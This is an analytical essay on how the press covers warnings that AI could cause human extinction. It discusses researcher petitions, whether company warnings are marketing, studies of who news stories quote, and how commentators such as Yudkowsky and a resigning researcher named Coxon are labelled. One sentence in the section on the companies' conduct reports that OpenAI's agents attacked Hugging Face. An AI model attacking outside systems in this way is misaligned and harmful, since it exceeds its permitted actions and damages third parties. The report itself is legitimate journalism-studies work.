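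Gold is right that Hubinger's job title makes the figure sound better founded than it is. Dropping the figure would not solve the problem, though, because readers would have only the word "could" to go on. With the figure, they at least know how worried Hubinger is, provided that nobody presents it as a measurement.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies were "overplaying" the idea that they can slow down only if everybody does. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing," he said, "you should just slow down."

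### What a list of names can prove

In a field of 20,000 researchers, roughly the number Grace's team tried to reach in 2023, one campaigner could persuade 1,000 to sign a letter in favour of slowing AI down, and a rival could persuade another 1,000 to sign a letter against it. Each could truthfully announce that a thousand researchers were on their side, but neither letter would show what the other 18,000 thought.

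A list of signatures doesn't show how many people read the text and decided whether to sign. If a thousand people sign a letter, nobody can tell whether the organisers asked two thousand or a hundred thousand. The AI Impacts survey had a low response rate, 15%, but readers can see how much is missing and work out how far the result might be off.

The share of eligible people who signed is easiest to estimate for *Pacing the Frontier*, because nearly all of its signers work for a handful of companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's headcount at more than 5,000 in November, so the 533 employees who signed on the first day would be about one in ten. The share was probably somewhat higher in July, when the company may have been smaller. But it doesn't measure support, because some employees who didn't sign may not have seen the statement yet, and others may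 have seen no point in telling the government something their chief executive was already telling it. Fear may also have kept some from signing, since 267 of the first day's 1,134 signers chose to stay anonymous.

Organisers can also get more signatures by asking for less. Coxon, Hubinger and Nanda all signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, alongside people who did not want a pause. Another signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that humanity must slow the race "to survive". The signatures therefore show the least that these people were prepared to say, and some of them believed something much more alarming. With a strongly worded letter, on the other hand, people who agree with most of it may refuse to sign.

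Signatures are useful for disproving sweeping claims. One serious researcher who worries about extinction is enough to disprove the claim that none do, and Hinton and Bengio had both signed a statement on that risk by May 2023. Another thousand names would add nothing to that argument. Similarly, the views of LeCun and Jordan disprove the claim that every serious researcher is worried.

### Are the warnings marketing?

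Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about threats to humanity to make their products seem "all-powerful" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Axios mentions another suspected motive, inviting regulation that would favour the companies already in the lead. If the warnings were marketing, one would expect them to come from people who profit from a higher valuation, to be milder in private than in public, and to do the companies little harm.

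Coxon does not fit this pattern well. He left Anthropic after four months, which he told Axios was two months before he would have owned any of his shares in the company. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives as well. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, he was outside its headquarters speaking to protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

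Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and "express fear privately". Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios' reporters talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". Most of these people are unnamed, so outsiders cannot check the accounts, but the accounts are consistent. Hubinger's public statement that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" is also unlikely to be marketing.

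The companies' conduct is more mixed. OpenAI paused part of its development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and in late September it said it had held back a model more powerful than the ones it was selling. Those decisions presumably cost money. But OpenAI deserves only limited credit for disclosing the attack, since Hugging Face had already detected it and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic also launched new models that September.

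Their record on promises and laws is worse. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that the company lobbied to weaken safety bills. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat in July and growing use of commercial AI by armed forces that some companies had once refused to work with. New York Assembly member Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

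A company that races ahead may still be sincere in its fears, since it may build because it expects its rival to. But that doesn't explain lobbying against compulsory audits, which would bind the rival too. The lobbying also counts against the view that the warnings are a ploy to get regulation. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors would have little reason to oppose audits, unless it wanted only rules that placed no burden on itself.

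In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Critics and defenders can both cite the warning, though it is weak evidence for either side. American companies must tell investors about serious risks and may face lawsuits if they leave one out, so Anthropic may have included the warning more for legal reasons than out of fear or to promote itself. The warning did not deter investors, who valued the company at about $1.76 trillion on the first day of trading.

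The evidence strongly suggests that the people giving these warnings believe them, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right. People who already believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to join an AI company, where they spend every day among others who believe it too, so they could all sincerely hold the same mistaken view.

A narrower version of the charge, that a reputation for caution helps Anthropic recruit staff and raise money, also survives. The company hardly denies this. Its spokesperson told Nolan that it wants to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", and companies compete to win business. The dispute is over whether Anthropic has earned the reputation, and some of its harshest critics take the danger very seriously. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company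 "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

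## Who is quoted in news about AI and its dangers

Most people who heard about Coxon's resignation probably heard about it from the news, along with whatever other opinions the reporter chose to include. Critics make two seemingly contradictory complaints about how journalists choose these opinions.

One criticism of the press is that it gives too much space to people who predict doom, some of them outsiders with no research record in AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, writes of an "AI panic" in which journalists play up extinction and divert attention from discrimination, inequality and AI's use of energy and water. Another criticism is that the press defers to the technology industry, quoting its staff and repeating its claims. Nielsen considered both criticisms in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, published in May 2024, when he directed the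 Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford. He acknowledged plenty of sensational coverage of killer robots but concluded that news about AI "tends to be led by industry sources".

Both complaints can be true of the same article. If Sam Altman warns that AI could do great harm and a reporter prints the warning without comment, the reporter is both spreading alarm and deferring to industry. To tell the complaints apart, a researcher has to know who is speaking, what they say and how the reporter treats it. In content analyses, researchers sort articles or speakers into fixed categories and count them, and they have mostly measured only one of these three things at a time.

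### Before ChatGPT

Nielsen relied partly on work from his own institute, where a team led by J. Scott Brennen found in 2018 that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. About 33% of the sources in the articles came from industry and 17% from universities.

A year later, Brennen and three colleagues studied press mentions of academics for the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* They used Google Scholar to find the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, then counted how often 34 British and 80 American outlets had mentioned each one in connection with AI between September 1980 and September 2019. Of the 300 academics, 49 also had ties to industry. Those 49 received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. On average, they were each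 mentioned about nine times as often as the other academics. More than half of the 300 had never appeared in the news.

One obvious explanation is that companies have large press offices and most universities don't. Companies also tend to hire famous academics, so some of the 49 may have had press attention before they joined industry. One British journalist told the team that every academic in the field "ends up working at DeepMind".

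The study is a poor test of the complaint about outsiders because it listed only people with a university email address. Musk and Yudkowsky would have been left out however often newspapers quoted them. Its most relevant finding is that two of the twelve most mentioned academics were philosophers rather than computer scientists. The news coverage it examined also ended three years before ChatGPT was released.

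Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles published from July 2021 to June 2022, the last year before ChatGPT. The articles came from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* and dealt with AI in the headline or first paragraph. Three graduate students recorded the benefits and costs each article mentioned, whether it used the language of hype or disappointment, and the kinds of people it cited. Company staff appeared in 155 articles, experts from outside companies in 134, and activists in eight.

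Although many of the sources were company people, more than half the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and disappointment was more common than hype. Only a few mentioned the threat to humanity. It mattered more whether company people were the only sources. When every source had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% of articles stressed benefits over costs. The share was 46% when the article also included other sources, and 12% when no source had a stake. The causation may partly run the other way, since a reporter writing about a promising new product will naturally call the people who made it.

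The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. The study counted university researchers as having a stake if they had built the product themselves. Like others with a stake, these researchers were noticeably more positive about their own work, so academics are not always independent of the products they discuss. The study also found more critical coverage than people had assumed.

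### German newspapers after ChatGPT

The most careful count of speakers comes from Germany. *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) covers 905 articles about ChatGPT and similar systems, published from November 2022 to the start of April 2024 in ten newspapers and magazines, including *Bild*, *Die Zeit*, *Der Spiegel* and four regional papers. Software picked out people's names, and a coder kept those quoted on language models. That left 1,247 appearances in 689 articles, or about two per article.

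Business and science were effectively tied, with 30.1% and 29.8% of the speakers, while politicians and officials made up 12%. If researchers at company laboratories such as Google DeepMind count as business, business has 34.4% and science 25.5%, a gap too large to be due to chance. Lüders and colleagues are cautious about this second version because they assumed, but could not confirm, that all the researchers they reclassified worked for profit-making firms.

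They also classified people by their knowledge. Anyone a journalist consults is an expert in a loose sense, but they counted only people with specialist knowledge of language models as experts in the narrower sense, and divided them into types.

| Type of expertise | What the person does | Example | Share of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performative | Builds AI applications | Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer | 41% |
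| Evaluating | Judges AI's effects on people and society | Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford | 25% |
| Epistemic | Studies how the technology works and can explain it | Kristian Kersting, professor of AI at Darmstadt | 20% |

The other 14% fitted none of these types. Speakers without specialist knowledge were either politicians or "people concerned", such as a pupil who uses ChatGPT for homework.

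The coder considered only speakers who had said something about language models. If the article called the speaker an expert, or if the speaker offered more than inside information, the coder noted what most of the speaker's statements were about. A program then used that topic and the part of society the speaker came from to assign a type of expert. If the speaker's position was clear enough, it determined the type by itself. Lüders and colleagues give the example of a tweet in which Altman called ChatGPT "incredibly limited". He counts as an expert in developing language models because he runs OpenAI. They write that the same remark from a musician would probably have been classed as "other".

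Business figures were quoted about as often as scientists, or somewhat more often, when sources are grouped by employer. When they are grouped by type of knowledge, people who build AI were quoted much more often than people who study it, and about 80% of the builders came from AI or software companies. Lüders and colleagues conclude that German readers got too few independent explanations of how the technology works. That seems right, although the "builders" include executives who may never have trained a model. Lüders and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement between coders on type of expertise was too low for firm conclusions.

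The two people quoted most in the German press were Musk, with 33 appearances, and Altman, with 32. If both counted as business voices, they supplied about one in six of that group's appearances. Otherwise the coverage was spread very widely, and 83% of the people quoted appeared only once.

In April 2023, the month after an open letter called for a six-month pause, people who build AI and people who judge its effects both briefly overtook ordinary users, who had dominated until then. Lüders and colleagues think the letter may have prompted this shift. They did not analyse what anyone said, so their figures don't show how many of these speakers were worried about extinction.

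### *The New York Times* in early 2024

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined AI articles that *The New York Times* published from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry, which is the figure that best supports the complaint about industry. Of the people mentioned, 61% worked in that industry and 3.5% belonged to civil society organisations.

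Barakat does not give the number of articles or the rules for deciding who belonged to the industry, so it is hard to know how far to trust the 67%. The figure also comes from only one newspaper over three months. Some of the articles were business or legal news, such as a report on a lawsuit that Musk's company X had lost against a group that researches online hate. People from the company are part of the news in a story like that, so quoting them is different from asking them to explain AI.

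She also noticed that the paper called people from technology companies "AI experts" but, in one article, called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". This single example doesn't show how common the difference was, but it fits her broader point that the paper treated industry as the natural source of knowledge about AI.

The 67% is more than twice the German figure. Some of that difference is probably real, but some may come from what each study counted. If ten articles each quote one executive and three professors, a critic could correctly say that industry appears in 100% of the articles or that it makes up 25% of the people quoted.

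| Coverage | Who counted | What they counted | Industry | Academics or other experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US newspapers, 2009–2018 | Chuan and two co-authors | Articles citing each group | 65% | 29% researchers, 24% other experts |
| Britain, 2018 | Brennen's team | Sources | 33% | 17% |
| Three US dailies, 2021–22 | Vicsek and colleagues | Articles citing each group | 75% | 64% |
| Ten German titles, 2022–24 | Lüders and colleagues | Appearances by people quoted | 30–34% | 26–30% |
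| *The New York Times*, early 2024 | Barakat | People quoted | 67% | At most 33% |

Industry leads in nearly every row. The size of its lead depends on the newspaper, the unit counted, and whether experts count as one group or several. In the Chuan study, which Lüders and colleagues cite, researchers and other experts together nearly match business.

### How much of the coverage is about extinction?

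None of these studies of sources covers catastrophic risk in much depth. The best evidence on it comes from two large studies of topics by the same three researchers.

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) were able to download 42,853 English-language articles that mentioned AI, from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported a harm or risk and to sort each harm into a category. An article could fall into several categories.

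| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting any harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category, which included extinction, loss of control and misalignment, contained about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of everything the team had downloaded. By these figures, the free English-language press ran seven articles about economic, political and other societal harms for every one about existential risk.

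Whether 7% is too much coverage depends on how expert concern is measured. In the UCL survey, 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, which an editor could use to argue for less coverage. But in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, around four in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which could justify more.

The share of articles mentioning existential risk varied modestly by region. It was 9.0% in both Europe and the Middle East, 6.7% in North America, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, at 9.1% against 6.8%. The share reached 23.1% in right-leaning outlets in Australia and its neighbours, but the sample there was very small. The same outlets mentioned societal risks in 61.5% of their articles, and the two percentages match 3 and 8 articles out of 13.

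GPT-4o sorted the harms imperfectly. Two of the researchers classified 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly with each other, but GPT-4o agreed with them much less. They kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases they had found, and in some of those more than a third of its labels disagreed with theirs. The true figure could therefore easily be 5% or 10% instead of 7.2%, but it is very unlikely to be 40%. The team also lost about three quarters of the articles to paywalls and dead links, so the sample probably under-represents papers such as *The New York Times*.

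A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), compared 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period, this time using seven categories from a risk database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20.0% of American articles and 21.4% of Israeli ones.

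The category that makes up a fifth of the coverage, nearly three times the figure from the 27 countries, includes much more than killer AI. It covers both an AI that wipes out humanity and a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. The examples from American outlets divide along political lines. Left-leaning outlets wrote about systems that were not capable or robust enough, and right-leaning ones about systems dangerous enough to "annihilate humankind" or take control of civilisation. These are only examples, and the study does not count extinction separately. Still, they suggest that two readers could both see a good deal of news about "AI safety" and form opposite ideas of what was wrong with the technology.

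### British newspapers in the spring of 2023

If predictions of doom ever dominated press coverage of AI, it was most likely in Britain in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied British headlines about AI from the first five months of 2023 and classified 248 of them, or 37%, as "impending danger". That is far above 7%, but a headline can warn of danger to jobs or schools, and headlines are usually more alarming than the articles below them.

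*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025) looks specifically at existential risk. It is a master's dissertation from the London School of Economics and should be weighed accordingly. Horváthová searched British newspapers from 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023 and found 196 relevant articles in 33 papers, with a peak in May. Nerlich found about the same number for 2007 to June 2023, so the totals evidently depend heavily on the search terms. Most of the articles Horváthová found mentioned existential risk only in passing.

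She read five of the articles closely. The *Daily Mail* cited Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak in an article asking whether AI could destroy humanity. *The Independent* reported the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and quoted Hassabis, Altman, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. In *The Guardian*, the novelist Stephen Marche called the whole idea silly. Two Oxford academics argued in *The Times* that humans were still in control. A Scottish paper briefly mentioned an "existential threat" before turning to local industry.

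Horváthová concludes that Musk, Altman and Hinton dominated the discussion, but her sample of five articles, which she chose for their variety, cannot establish that. She also acknowledges that her left-wing politics and her dislike of "distant apocalyptic futures" led her to the subject. Her list of voices is still informative because it is made up of company heads and eminent researchers. The closest to an outsider predicting catastrophe is Musk, who owns AI companies. Marche, a novelist and essayist, was arguing against predictions of doom.

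### What a count of quotations leaves out

The main difficulty with counting names is that a reporter may quote a claim either because they believe it or to rebut it. Marche's article mentions Musk and the pause letter to dismiss them, but a simple count would still record another appearance for Musk. Counting people also gives a sentence near the end of an article the same weight as a headline.

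"Industry" is an equally imprecise category. It groups Altman, who runs an AI company, with Hubinger, who does alignment research at one. In the German study, it also included businesspeople who merely used ChatGPT. From July to September 2023, about half of the business speakers appeared as users without specialist knowledge of AI. A high industry total therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a newspaper relied heavily on AI companies.

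The German scheme is no better at classifying people from outside both universities and companies. Yudkowsky's institute is a non-profit that does research, so a coder could reasonably put him under science or under non-profit organisations. If his expertise counted as "evaluating", he would share a category with a consumer advocate and the thriller writer John Grisham, both of whom German papers quoted on AI. Coxon might not count as an expert, even though he trained models and Altman, who would qualify automatically, did not. The scheme excludes whistleblowers who offer only inside information, and in his most quoted remark Coxon reported what his colleagues believed.

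News from September 2026 would be even harder to classify under these schemes. The people who raised the alarm that month included Hubinger, Marks, Pachocki and Amodei, all employees of AI companies. The coverage would probably count as industry-dominated in a study of sources and as a surge of doom in a study of topics, so it would seem to support both complaints.

No study of who is quoted in news about AI and its dangers yet covers articles published after October 2024. Among the newest papers, Lüders and colleagues (2026) studied articles up to April 2024, and Vicsek and colleagues (2026) studied articles from before ChatGPT. No one has separately counted, for any year, commentators without academic posts who speak about existential risk.

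### Which complaint has the better evidence?

The counts support the complaint that industry gets more than its share of quotations in British news in 2018 and *The New York Times* in early 2024. They support it only weakly for German papers between late 2022 and early 2024, which quoted scientists nearly as often as industry. It is less certain whether reporters deferred to the industry people they quoted. Company staff appeared in three quarters of the articles in the three American dailies in 2021–22, but the tone was still cautious.

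The evidence gives less support to the complaint about doom-minded outsiders, at least up to October 2024. Existential risk took up a small part of the free English-language coverage of AI, and British papers covering it in 2023 seem to have relied on executives and famous scientists. Outsiders may still be prominent within that small part. If someone like Yudkowsky were quoted in half of the 1,180 articles on existential risk, he would barely show up in a study of all AI news, but he would greatly influence what readers thought about extinction.

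To find out, researchers would have to start with articles about catastrophic risk and treat each person's statement in each article as a separate item. Coders would answer the same questions about every statement.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What work does the speaker do? | Machine learning research, safety research, running a company, other |
| Who employs the speaker? | University, AI company, non-profit, nobody, other |
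| What does the speaker claim? | That catastrophe is possible, likely, a priority or a reason to slow down, or the denial of one of these |
| What does the article do with the claim? | Supports it, disputes it, reports it without comment |
| How prominent is it? | Headline, opening paragraphs, later |

A random sample of 400 statements would give each percentage to within about five points, or somewhat less precisely if many statements came from the same articles. There should be one sample from before 8 September 2026 and another from after it, and both should include paywalled newspapers.

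The complaint about outsiders would be wrong if, say, 60% of the statements predicting catastrophe came from researchers at AI companies and 5% from people who neither do research nor hold an academic post. The complaint about deference would be right if reporters disputed 10% of executives' claims and 40% of professors' claims, however many statements came from each group.

Coders would still disagree about whether people like Yudkowsky are experts. The remedy is to publish facts about each speaker, such as job, employer and research record, beside the coders' label. Critics who disagree with a label could then redo the count.

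## How commentators without academic posts are presented and how much weight they should get

A reporter who quotes someone on human extinction has only a few words to introduce them. "Physicist", "AI expert", "doomer" and "whistleblower" may all be accurate, but the choice of label can influence how seriously readers take the same claim. Coverage of Hawking and Musk, then of Yudkowsky, and most recently of Coxon shows how much these labels vary. This small sample was chosen because the people and articles were prominent, so it can illustrate reporting habits but not show how common they are.

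### Hawking and Musk, 2014 to 2018

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) calls prestigious commentators like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. Galanos followed their warnings through the press between 2014 and 2018 and traced their effect on government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and Galanos recommends that governments include them when making policy.

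The article that Hawking published in *The Independent* in May 2014 fits this account only partly. One of his three co-authors, Stuart Russell, was an AI specialist who had co-written a standard textbook on the subject, but Hawking was better known. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* puts the "famed physicist" first when it describes the warning, and calls another co-author, Max Tegmark, a leading AI researcher. Tegmark was known as a cosmologist in 2014 and took up machine learning later.

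Repeated coverage then made fame something like a qualification. Nerlich found that Musk's name appeared more often in British newspapers from 2015, alongside those of Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees. In 2017 Musk signed a call to ban autonomous weapons, and Nerlich's own summary of the coverage lists him with "115 other specialists". One computer scientist the press did quote, Nigel Shadbolt, had a different worry. He told *The Guardian* in 2015 that quite simple programs could be dangerous if enough of them were running, and Nerlich calls him "a lone voice".

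Musk is still treated as an authority on the subject. According to a list compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, Senator Ted Cruz asked him in March 2025 how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, and Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%".

The celebrities' influence on governments is less clear. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that American documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. By September 2023, the Commission's president was repeating the language of that year's extinction statement. This doesn't necessarily contradict Galanos, because officials can discuss a warning without accepting it. For example, the White House's October 2016 report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, considered superintelligence and concluded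 that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy.

Galanos criticizes who got a hearing, but this does not show that what they said was wrong. In 2017 Hawking said that the real risk was competence rather than malice, because a very capable system would be good at achieving goals that might not match people's own. That is a fair summary of Russell's argument, but readers had no way to know whether the view was common or rare among AI researchers. Reporters could have told them, since some survey figures already existed. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), a response to the publicity around Musk and Hawking, began with a survey of the most cited living AI scientists.

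### Yudkowsky in TIME and after his book

On 29 March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. The magazine introduced him as a decision theorist who had worked on aligning AGI since 2001 and was "widely regarded as a founder of the field". That description is reasonable if "the field" means alignment, but a hurried reader could think it means AI.

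Yudkowsky wrote that many researchers "steeped in these issues" thought the most likely result of building superhuman AI was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He did not say how many researchers he meant, quote any of them or cite a survey, though AI Impacts had already published results from its 2022 survey. "Most likely" implies a probability above 50%, but the median estimate was 25% even at the 2026 summit for people who work on existential risk.

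The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News read from the essay at a White House press briefing and attributed it to "an expert" from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An opinion essay was being treated as an expert's finding within a day, much faster than in the process Galanos described.

Other outlets described him very differently. *The New York Times*, in a 2023 explainer reprinted by the Oman Observer, called him "a young writer" who began warning about AI in the early 2000s. When his book with Soares came out in September 2025, most of the labels referred to his message. Kaste (2025) covered the book for the American broadcaster NPR, and China Daily (2026) discussed it in a January column.

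| Outlet | Type of article | How it labelled Yudkowsky or his claim |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, 2023 | His own essay | "Widely regarded as a founder of the field" |
| *The New York Times*, 2023 | Explainer | "A young writer" |
| *The New York Times*, 2025 | Profile by Kevin Roose | "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom" |
| *Wired*, 2025 | Article by Steven Levy | One of "The Doomers Who Insist AI Will Kill Us All" |
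| *The Atlantic*, 2025 | Essay by Adam Becker | "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying" |
| *New Scientist*, 2025 | Review by Jacob Aron | "No, AI isn't going to kill us all" |
| NPR, 2025 | Report by Kaste | A view held by "researchers into AI safety" |
| China Daily, 2026 | Column | One of the AI "doomers" |

Calling Yudkowsky a "prophet" or a "doomer" suggests how readers should feel about him without describing what he knows. "Writer" is accurate but leaves out his two decades at a research institute. A more useful introduction would be "a self-taught researcher who has studied the control of superintelligent AI for over 20 years, does not build AI systems himself and campaigns for a worldwide ban". It is longer, but both his admirers and his critics could accept it.

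None of the journalists in the table is a machine learning researcher. Becker, who wrote the harshest piece, trained as an astrophysicist and is now a science writer. If lacking a research record in machine learning is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's book, it is also a reason to discount much of the criticism of it.

NPR (2025) gave its audience a reading list for and against the book. It included a short version of the book's argument and Becker's rebuttal, both from *The Atlantic*, along with research by METR and sceptical analysis from experts on how soon human-level AI might arrive. This is more than most readers get. But those experts address timing, and someone who read the whole list might still not know how many researchers expect extinction.

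### Coxon and his colleagues in September 2026

Coxon's posts had more than 150 million views within two days. His warning was not new, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why it had spread when so many others had not. Coxon was almost unknown, so reporters had to decide quickly what to call him.

Coxon said he had spent three years "doing pretraining research" at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan called him a researcher in the headline and an engineer in the opening sentence. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, called him a safety researcher who had been "leading pretraining efforts" at both companies. Coxon, who was 27, was a member of a team rather than its head, and he had not claimed to specialise in safety. The most careful wording is in a BBC report reprinted by Nairobi Law Monthly,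 in which Coxon "described himself as" an AI researcher who had just quit. Another version, reprinted by GDN Online, calls him an AI researcher without attributing the description to him.

Headlines also differed in how many people they seemed to represent. Zeteo advertised "9 AI Experts" warning of extinction and listed current and former company staff with their job titles. Brown (2026) was more modest in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, whose summary attributed the claim to "people in the artificial intelligence industry". "Some researchers" is true but doesn't indicate how many hold the view.

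The table compares five reports from the first days: those by Huamani, Chivers and GDN Online, Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026), and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

| Report | Label for those giving the warning | AI researchers in support | Critics | Survey cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huamani | "Anthropic researcher" | Coxon and two unnamed employees | Unnamed sceptics | No |
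| Constantin | "Senior scientists at rival labs" | Hubinger, Marks, Christiano, Hinton | Gary Marcus, a Pentagon official | No |
| Axios | "Leading AI researchers" | Hubinger, Christiano, Hinton | None | No |
| Chivers | "Top AI pioneers" | Christiano, Hinton | None | No |
| GDN Online | "Top safety researcher" | Hubinger, Coxon | Wendy Hall, a computer scientist | No |

The job titles were mostly right, and readers could usually tell who worked for Anthropic. But none of the five articles quotes a machine learning researcher who thinks the danger is remote. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, and Hall said she was shocked but questioned motives, saying some of the posts could be marketing. LeCun and Jordan, who reject the warning, appeared in separate articles. Someone who read an article about Coxon and another about LeCun would have heard both sides, but most people probably did not read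 both.

Reporters on a deadline could not survey the field, but they could have quoted the AI Impacts survey. Axios instead gave individual estimates from Hinton, Amodei and Musk, though its *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) included a useful warning that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The BBC report in GDN Online said the debate was moving from whether AI poses a risk to how big the risk is. That describes the people quoted fairly well, but not LeCun.

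### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, credentials and other appraisals of the experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, and academic posts are a poor guide to who understands AI. The remaining criteria for deciding how to treat a speaker are whether others agree with them, how good their arguments are, and what interests they have. Each criterion has supporters who would put it first.

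### Report the spread of specialist opinion first

On this view, an article about the risk should tell readers how widely specialists' estimates vary before it introduces any one person's. It can then quote any claim by Hawking, Yudkowsky or Coxon, and readers will know whether it is typical. Some journalists already do a rough version of this. An article reposted by The Living Library notes that fears of extinction "split the field" and quotes LeCun calling them "preposterously ridiculous". The Conversation asked several academics whether AI poses an existential risk and printed each one's yes or no with reasons. However, a yes can mean a probability of 2% or 90%, and a handful of academics cannot represent the views of thousands.

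Starting from specialists can mislead, because a whole field can be wrong. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, observes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, partly because its basic theory is vague and partly because excitement about AI brings them opportunities. Researchers may also be biased towards dismissing the risk. *Facing AI extinction* (2023) is by a researcher who had once assumed that his colleagues must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". If he is right, survey answers partly reflect what researchers feel they can believe without looking foolish.

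But reporting what specialists think is different from telling readers to believe it. A sentence on the range of specialists' answers keeps readers from mistaking one person's view for the whole field's, even if the whole field is wrong. Leaving out the survey doesn't remove the bias, because the reporter will then quote one or two people from the same field. The age of the surveys is a more serious problem, so reporters should give the date as well as the figure.

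### Judge the argument, not the credential

Yudkowsky, like anyone else who has thought hard about a subject without the usual career, would do best under a rule that ignores credentials. Attempts to rank him suggest why that rule is attractive. In *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, the blogger alfredmacdonald compared Yudkowsky's citations with those of others in the debate. Yudkowsky came eighth out of eleven, with a record on the border between an associate professor's and a full professor's. The blogger called his views "objectively fringe" because better-qualified experts disagree with him. But comparing citations also puts a man with no degree on a level with professors, and it would rank Hinton and Bengio, who are both very worried about AI, above almost everyone who is not.

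Most readers and reporters cannot check an argument about how neural networks learn. If they judge by what sounds convincing, they will favour fluent speakers and good storytellers. That is why people rely on credentials, as they do when choosing a surgeon.

A reporter can examine one part of an argument without judging all of it. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. A journalist can ask a machine learning researcher who disagrees whether constant testing and retraining undermine the comparison, then print both views. Readers may still be unable to decide who is right, but they will know what the disagreement is about. A review or long profile has room for this, but a 400-word news story usually does not.

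It also helps to separate what a speaker has seen from what the speaker predicts. Coxon is a good witness to what staff at two leading companies fear, but a much weaker guide to whether those fears are correct. Hall's interview with the security specialist Artem Dinaburg separated his observations from his predictions. Hawking was neither a witness nor a specialist in AI. His fame was a reason to report his worry, but it added almost nothing to the evidence that the worry was justified.

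### Disclose employers, funders and movements

The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks reporters leave out the most important context when they cover what she calls an "AI panic". In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she traces much of the alarm to effective altruism and to the rationality movement, an overlapping community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the LessWrong forum. She writes that three wealthy donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, funded hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk, but that news stories rarely mentioned the donors. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, which might matter to readers who see it described as a non-profit.

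Weiss-Blatt wants journalists to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the speaker's work. She also advises them to avoid presenting AI as a choice between utopia and apocalypse, to stop describing it as if it had human motives, and to quote balanced people who offer evidence.

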